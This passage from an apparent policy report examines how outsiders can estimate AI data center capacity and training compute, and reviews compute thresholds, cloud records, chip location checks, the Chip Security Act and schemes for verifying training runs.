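Epoch's cooling model gave 210.5 MW of cooling for a Google building in Omaha with seven towers of two fans each, close to the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow in a permit. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so they are not a fully independent test.

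The model's power estimate can be badly wrong if an analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. Epoch first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model also does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

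Abilene is one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that its eight buildings have 824 MW of computing equipment and 1.019 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's six sources for the total power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW is for computing. Epoch's usual 80% range, a factor of 1.4 either way, would put the site's computing equipment at about 590 to 1,150 MW. The true range is probably narrower, because Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each, matching Epoch's estimate.

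A quarter of the Abilene total is still an extrapolation. Epoch's latest high-resolution image was from late July. Epoch assumes that the last two buildings were running by 1 November because an earlier building took about seven months to go from a similar stage to operation.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that site at 340 MW of computing equipment and 276,000 H100-equivalents. Quartz (2026) reported that the companies gave figures of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The mix of chips that Tom's Hardware described would come to about 251,000 H100-equivalents, 9% below Epoch's figure. The agreement is encouraging, but the sources overlap because Epoch also relies on company statements.

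Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of Sastry's co-authors, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they reveal little about the number or type of chips or how much power the chips use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips, but considers the images good enough for broad estimates and for checking companies' claims. Its studies of Colossus and of a data center in the United Arab Emirates found that announcements did not always match what was happening at the sites. Epoch's results support both positions. The images show how far construction has progressed and allow a rough estimate of power, but a good chip count also requires sales data or the owner's figures.

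### How much of the world's capacity Epoch tracks

Epoch AI has quickly expanded its coverage of AI data centers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By September 2026 Epoch tracked 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. In late November it tracked 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computing equipment, and on 3 December it estimated that it covered 46% of capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

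The list of known sites cannot rule out a run the size of the example elsewhere. If the untracked half of capacity uses power about as efficiently as the tracked sites, it amounts to some 18 GW, enough for about 700 Blackwell clusters that could each do the example run in 90 days. Even at the top of Epoch's range for coverage, the untracked capacity would be enough for about 160 such clusters. Most of these chips surely do other work, and many are in groups too small for such a run.

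Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It knows least about places where authorities do not publish permits. Sites below 100 MW are also easier to miss, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that they may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack the features analysts look for.

Most owners in the database have made little effort to hide their sites, and some publicise them. Epoch's success is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could find a cluster that a government or company wanted to keep secret. Sastry and colleagues mention that a cluster could be hidden underground or inside another industrial facility, though they knew of no underground AI supercomputer and expected concealment to be expensive. Hiding a site for the example run looks feasible for a determined government. Hiding a gigawatt site would be far harder, because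 the owner would also have to conceal its heat and power supply.

### From a site's capacity to a training run

According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 mainly for training, but its tenant Anthropic uses the site for inference. The chips got a new user and probably a different kind of work, and outsiders learned of the change from the companies' announcement. The buildings and cooling equipment would look much the same from above whether the chips were used for training or inference.

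Even with a perfect chip count, an observer can tell little about the size of any one run. Suppose Abilene is known to have exactly 1.019 million H100-equivalents. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the whole site could do 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. At the 17% average that NVIDIA gave for language-model training, the total would be 1.4 × 10^27, and at ByteDance's 55% it would be 4.4 × 10^27. Training with 8-bit numbers could double any of these figures.

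These figures are all upper limits for a model that OpenAI trained only at Abilene. With the same chips, OpenAI could have trained one huge model, trained 32 models of the example's size, or only served customers, so the observer cannot set a lower limit above zero. The model could also exceed the upper limit if OpenAI combined Abilene with another site or trained for longer than 90 days.

Data center capacity also changes more slowly than the work it is used for. Abilene's first building took about 16 months from the start of land clearing to full operation, which gave observers more than a year's notice. The example run could start and finish between two satellite images, and an image taken during the run would show only that the building was operating.

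### Shared sites, inference and smaller buildings

Large cloud companies make it harder to connect a site with a model, because they rent many of their chips to other companies and often keep secret who uses which building. At Colossus 2, outsiders cannot tell from the cooling how the three users divide the chips. Google clearly owns its Omaha site, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* still marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Some developers share an ordinary commercial building. Globaïa, which republishes Epoch's data, lists 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s that SpaceXAI has in an Atlanta building with several tenants, so the cooling there serves other companies' machines too.

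As more people use AI, a new data center becomes weaker evidence that its owner is preparing a large training run, because inference uses the same chips and makes the same heat as training. Inference already took up much of the industry's capacity before ChatGPT. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that 60% of its energy for machine learning went to inference from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's estimate that inference was 90% of its workload. A current breakdown is harder to find, and Epoch AI's figures for the five leading developers combine research, training and inference.

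Training has also become harder to distinguish from serving customers, because most of the chips used in reinforcement learning are running the model to generate text. Even an observer who knew that a cluster was generating text would not know whether the text was for customers or for training.

*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were looking for data centers of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects were taking too long. They wanted to meet current demand, which suggests they would use the capacity for inference at least as much as for training. But at Abilene's power per chip, a building of that size would hold 17,000 to 26,000 H100-equivalents and could complete the example run in about four to six months. It would be well below 100 MW, in the range where Epoch says its coverage is weakest.

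An outside observer can draw up a fairly good list of the companies with the capacity for the largest training runs, but cannot tell which of them has started one. That requires internal information, such as the developer's or cloud company's records or measurements from the chips.

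## Reporting rules, cloud records and chip tracking

A regulator who wants to know what a cluster is doing can get information from the developer, the cloud company that rents out the chips, or the chips themselves. The European Union and California already require developers to report on their largest models. Cloud companies keep detailed records, mainly for billing and maintenance. Checks on the chips are less mature, but the US Congress may soon require the simplest of them for exports.

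### What developers have to report

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, summarises three rules that apply when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What developers must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluate the model's safety, including by trying to make it misbehave | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents, and make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force, with penalties of up to $1 million |
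| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report the training run and disclose security and risk practices | October 2023 to January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

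The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The US order also covered clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That speed threshold was high. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could complete a run just above 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the run would have needed a report. The cluster would not have needed one, because its peak speed is only 6.4 × 10^19 operations per second even with 8-bit numbers.

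Developers usually estimate pretraining compute at six operations per parameter for each training token. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate includes only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly including all of its parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

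The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a lot of text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so to count these operations the developer needs a record of how many tokens the model generated.

A regulator can check a compute estimate against the hardware the developer used. At the chips' 16-bit peak speed, the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 could have supplied 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies a believable utilisation of 33%. If DeepSeek had claimed only 5 × 10^23 FLOP for the same hours, the implied utilisation of 5% would have been low enough to question.

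But the developer supplies both sets of numbers. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the US order set up an independent technical check on reported compute, and that the UK relies on developers agreeing to have their models tested. Developers can also report wrong numbers by mistake, as in the Nvidia job whose software reported about twice its true utilisation.

### Why thresholds age

A fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer near the frontier. When the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they reach ten times the threshold 17 months after first reaching it. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the Commission will have to supervise many unremarkable models by the end of 2028.

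Better software lets more capable models fall below a compute threshold. If it makes training three times as efficient each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^24 about two years later. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a quarter of the compute of the original GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher on Epoch's capability index. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it.

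Raising the threshold would cover fewer unremarkable models but miss more of the capable ones. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU figure to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can change the number, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. At 10^26 the presumption would no longer cover GPT-5, if Epoch's speculative estimate of its compute is right.

A threshold could instead be relative, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. A regulator could plausibly examine the 15 or so such models that Kumar and Manning expect each year. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which developers rarely disclose, and the threshold would still miss small but capable models. Thresholds work better as an easy first filter, used alongside tests of what models can do to catch the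 ones a threshold misses.

### What cloud companies know

A cloud company knows much more about its customers' computing than a satellite image can show. To bill them, it records who used which chips and for how many hours. To keep the data center running, it also tracks how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. Ansari rates these records as usable for oversight now, because the companies already collect them.

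For the example run, the records would show one customer using 32,000 linked H100s for 90 days. At peak speed, those chips would perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. At 17% to 55% utilisation, the actual total would be between 4 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so someone with only the bill could estimate the amount of computing to within a factor of about three.

The customer might have spent those hours on many small jobs or on inference. Patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity help tell the difference. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. It also does less well when a customer spreads training over several cloud companies.

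Cloud records also cover some frontier developers much better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their suppliers could check what they report. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train mostly on their own chips, so no outside company has billing records to check their figures against.

Several researchers want cloud companies to check their customers as banks do. Before renting out a large number of chips, a company would verify who owns and runs the customer's business and what the customer wants the chips for. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, would also have the company total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The company would not need to look at the customer's data or code, which addresses much of the privacy objection. A customer could still divide its work among cloud companies or countries, so the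 companies would have to share customer information, which is harder to reconcile with privacy.

These checks have made little progress in US law. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to write rules for foreign customers. The department proposed them in January 2024 but had not finalised them when the order ended a year later. The export rule of November 2026 serves part of the same purpose by requiring licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, but it does not require cloud companies to report what an American developer trains.

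### Registries and location checks

Reports and bills miss chips whose owners hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power, enough for 20 clusters of the size used in the example.

A chip registry would record where each chip is and who owns it. As a step toward one, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that companies notify the US government whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. But a smuggler can lie to a registry, so someone has to check the entries. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices into some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export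 Control* (2025). Those devices can follow a shipment, but regulators would also like to check chips that have been running for years.

One way to do that is to time a signal:

1. A trusted "landmark" server near the data center sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

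Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

200,000 km per second × t ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is within 100 km. The limit would be 150 km through air, where light travels faster. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours and equipment adds delays.

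Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary supporting location checks, points out that a chip's owner can slow its reply down but cannot speed it up. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply does not show where the chip is, since a nearby chip may have a poor connection. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else.

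Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Reuters reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a separate IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost at most $12.5 million a year, about the price of 480 H100s.

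CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. Its September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The report favours timed signals backed by physical inspections, with one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed owners several times. CSET expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

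A location check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the check in either case, so regulators would need the cloud company's customer records to tell the two cases apart.

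### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind for AI chips that leave the United States. It was not yet law on 9 December 2026, but it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass new export controls within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia led a successful effort, backed by the White House, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

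The Act has had support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, as The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired Huang's hearing on 3 December, endorsed it the same day.

In June, the Act's House sponsor offered a full text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), though the final wording may differ. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Exporters could use timed signals, regular inspections, or statements from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips. The last two would suit data centers without an internet connection. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden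 on American competitiveness.

None of this would apply to chips in the United States. The Act is meant to stop smuggling, and it would give regulators no new information about Colossus 2, Abilene or any other American site.

The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to take ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). That figure excludes what exporters would spend on the checks.

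Nvidia has said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It fears that foreign customers would otherwise stop trusting its products, and Chinese authorities have already questioned their security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The claim that tracking may be infeasible looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the account. But it already offers customers a tool that monitors their chips across data centers and can indicate what country the chips are in.

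The worry about trust is harder to dismiss. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, replies that a software update could time signals without seeing what the chip computes or being able to switch it off. It adds that the bill forbids kill switches and leaves location data with the companies unless there is a problem to report. The bill's June text gives weaker assurances on both points. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, which is not a ban, and it allows the government to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

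Foreign customers who dislike tracking have few alternatives for now, since Huawei cannot meet existing demand. If Chinese production grows in the 2030s, Nvidia could lose more sales because of tracking. Supporters argue that Nvidia could also gain some, because Washington could allow more exports to countries such as Malaysia if it could check that the chips stayed there.

People inside the supply chain can also provide information. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would protect and reward those who report chip smuggling, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. When Rocco wrote, the bill still needed House approval.

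### Checking the training itself

A regulator who knew the location of every chip would still not know what the chips were computing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters held in its memory, a short code that changes if any parameter changes but does not reveal the parameters. The developer would keep a log of every training run, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the model.

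Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer which logged run had produced them. They would then repeat randomly chosen parts of that run and compare the results with the log. An undeclared run would leave fingerprints that matched no log. The scheme works only if the inspectors know about all the large groups of chips, so it also needs something like a chip registry.

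Inspectors may not have to repeat much of the run. Suppose a log has 1,000 equal segments and the developer has falsified 5% of them. If inspectors repeat k segments, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is about

1 − 0.95^k

With 60 segments, the chance is 95%. Repeating 6% of the example run would cost about $11 million at the October rental price. A developer that falsified only a few segments would be much harder to catch.

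Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so a repeated segment may not match the log exactly, and inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept. Inspectors would also need to run the developer's code on its data, which the developer will want to keep secret. Developers already save copies of their models during training, and recent chips can prove their identity, but the complete scheme is still only a design.

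A simpler idea is to have each chip count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. One alternative is to spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Together they would stop it from working once it had used up a licensed amount of computing. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another alternative is to put the chip and a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure. This design is easier to protect, but a single fault could defeat it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.

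Neither alternative has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If companies began now, regulators could start relying on it between 2032 and 2034.

Because any one method may fail, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining six largely independent layers of verification in a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The proposal is meant for international agreements in which each country would need evidence that the others were keeping to limits on AI development. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes now, but much of the hardware does not exist yet.

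A monitoring device also gives attackers something new to break into, and could be used for spying. Ansari argues that the device doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tried to tamper with it. Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle. The risk of being caught would probably deter a company, which has to stay in business under the regulator, more than a government willing to break the agreement openly.

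### Computing that the thresholds miss

In a modelling study, Rahman found that distributed training weakens rules based on cluster size. Rahman recommends measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower programmes, which could restore much of the oversight when combined with inspections.

Inference is a more basic problem for thresholds because it can make a model more capable without increasing its training compute. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a model could have such a capability while staying well below the general thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. None of the threshold rules Ansari examines attaches any duty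 to inference.

Regulators could also monitor inference through cloud companies, but the privacy objection is much stronger than for training. A training run involves one large customer using chips for a few months, while inference involves millions of people, and checking what they do with a model can mean reading what they type. Customers' identities are also harder to check because software sends many of the requests automatically.

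Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible methods for overseeing inference rely on technology already in commercial use. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable government running the model itself. Methods that depend on a cloud company are also much less effective for open-weight models, because people can run these on their own chips.
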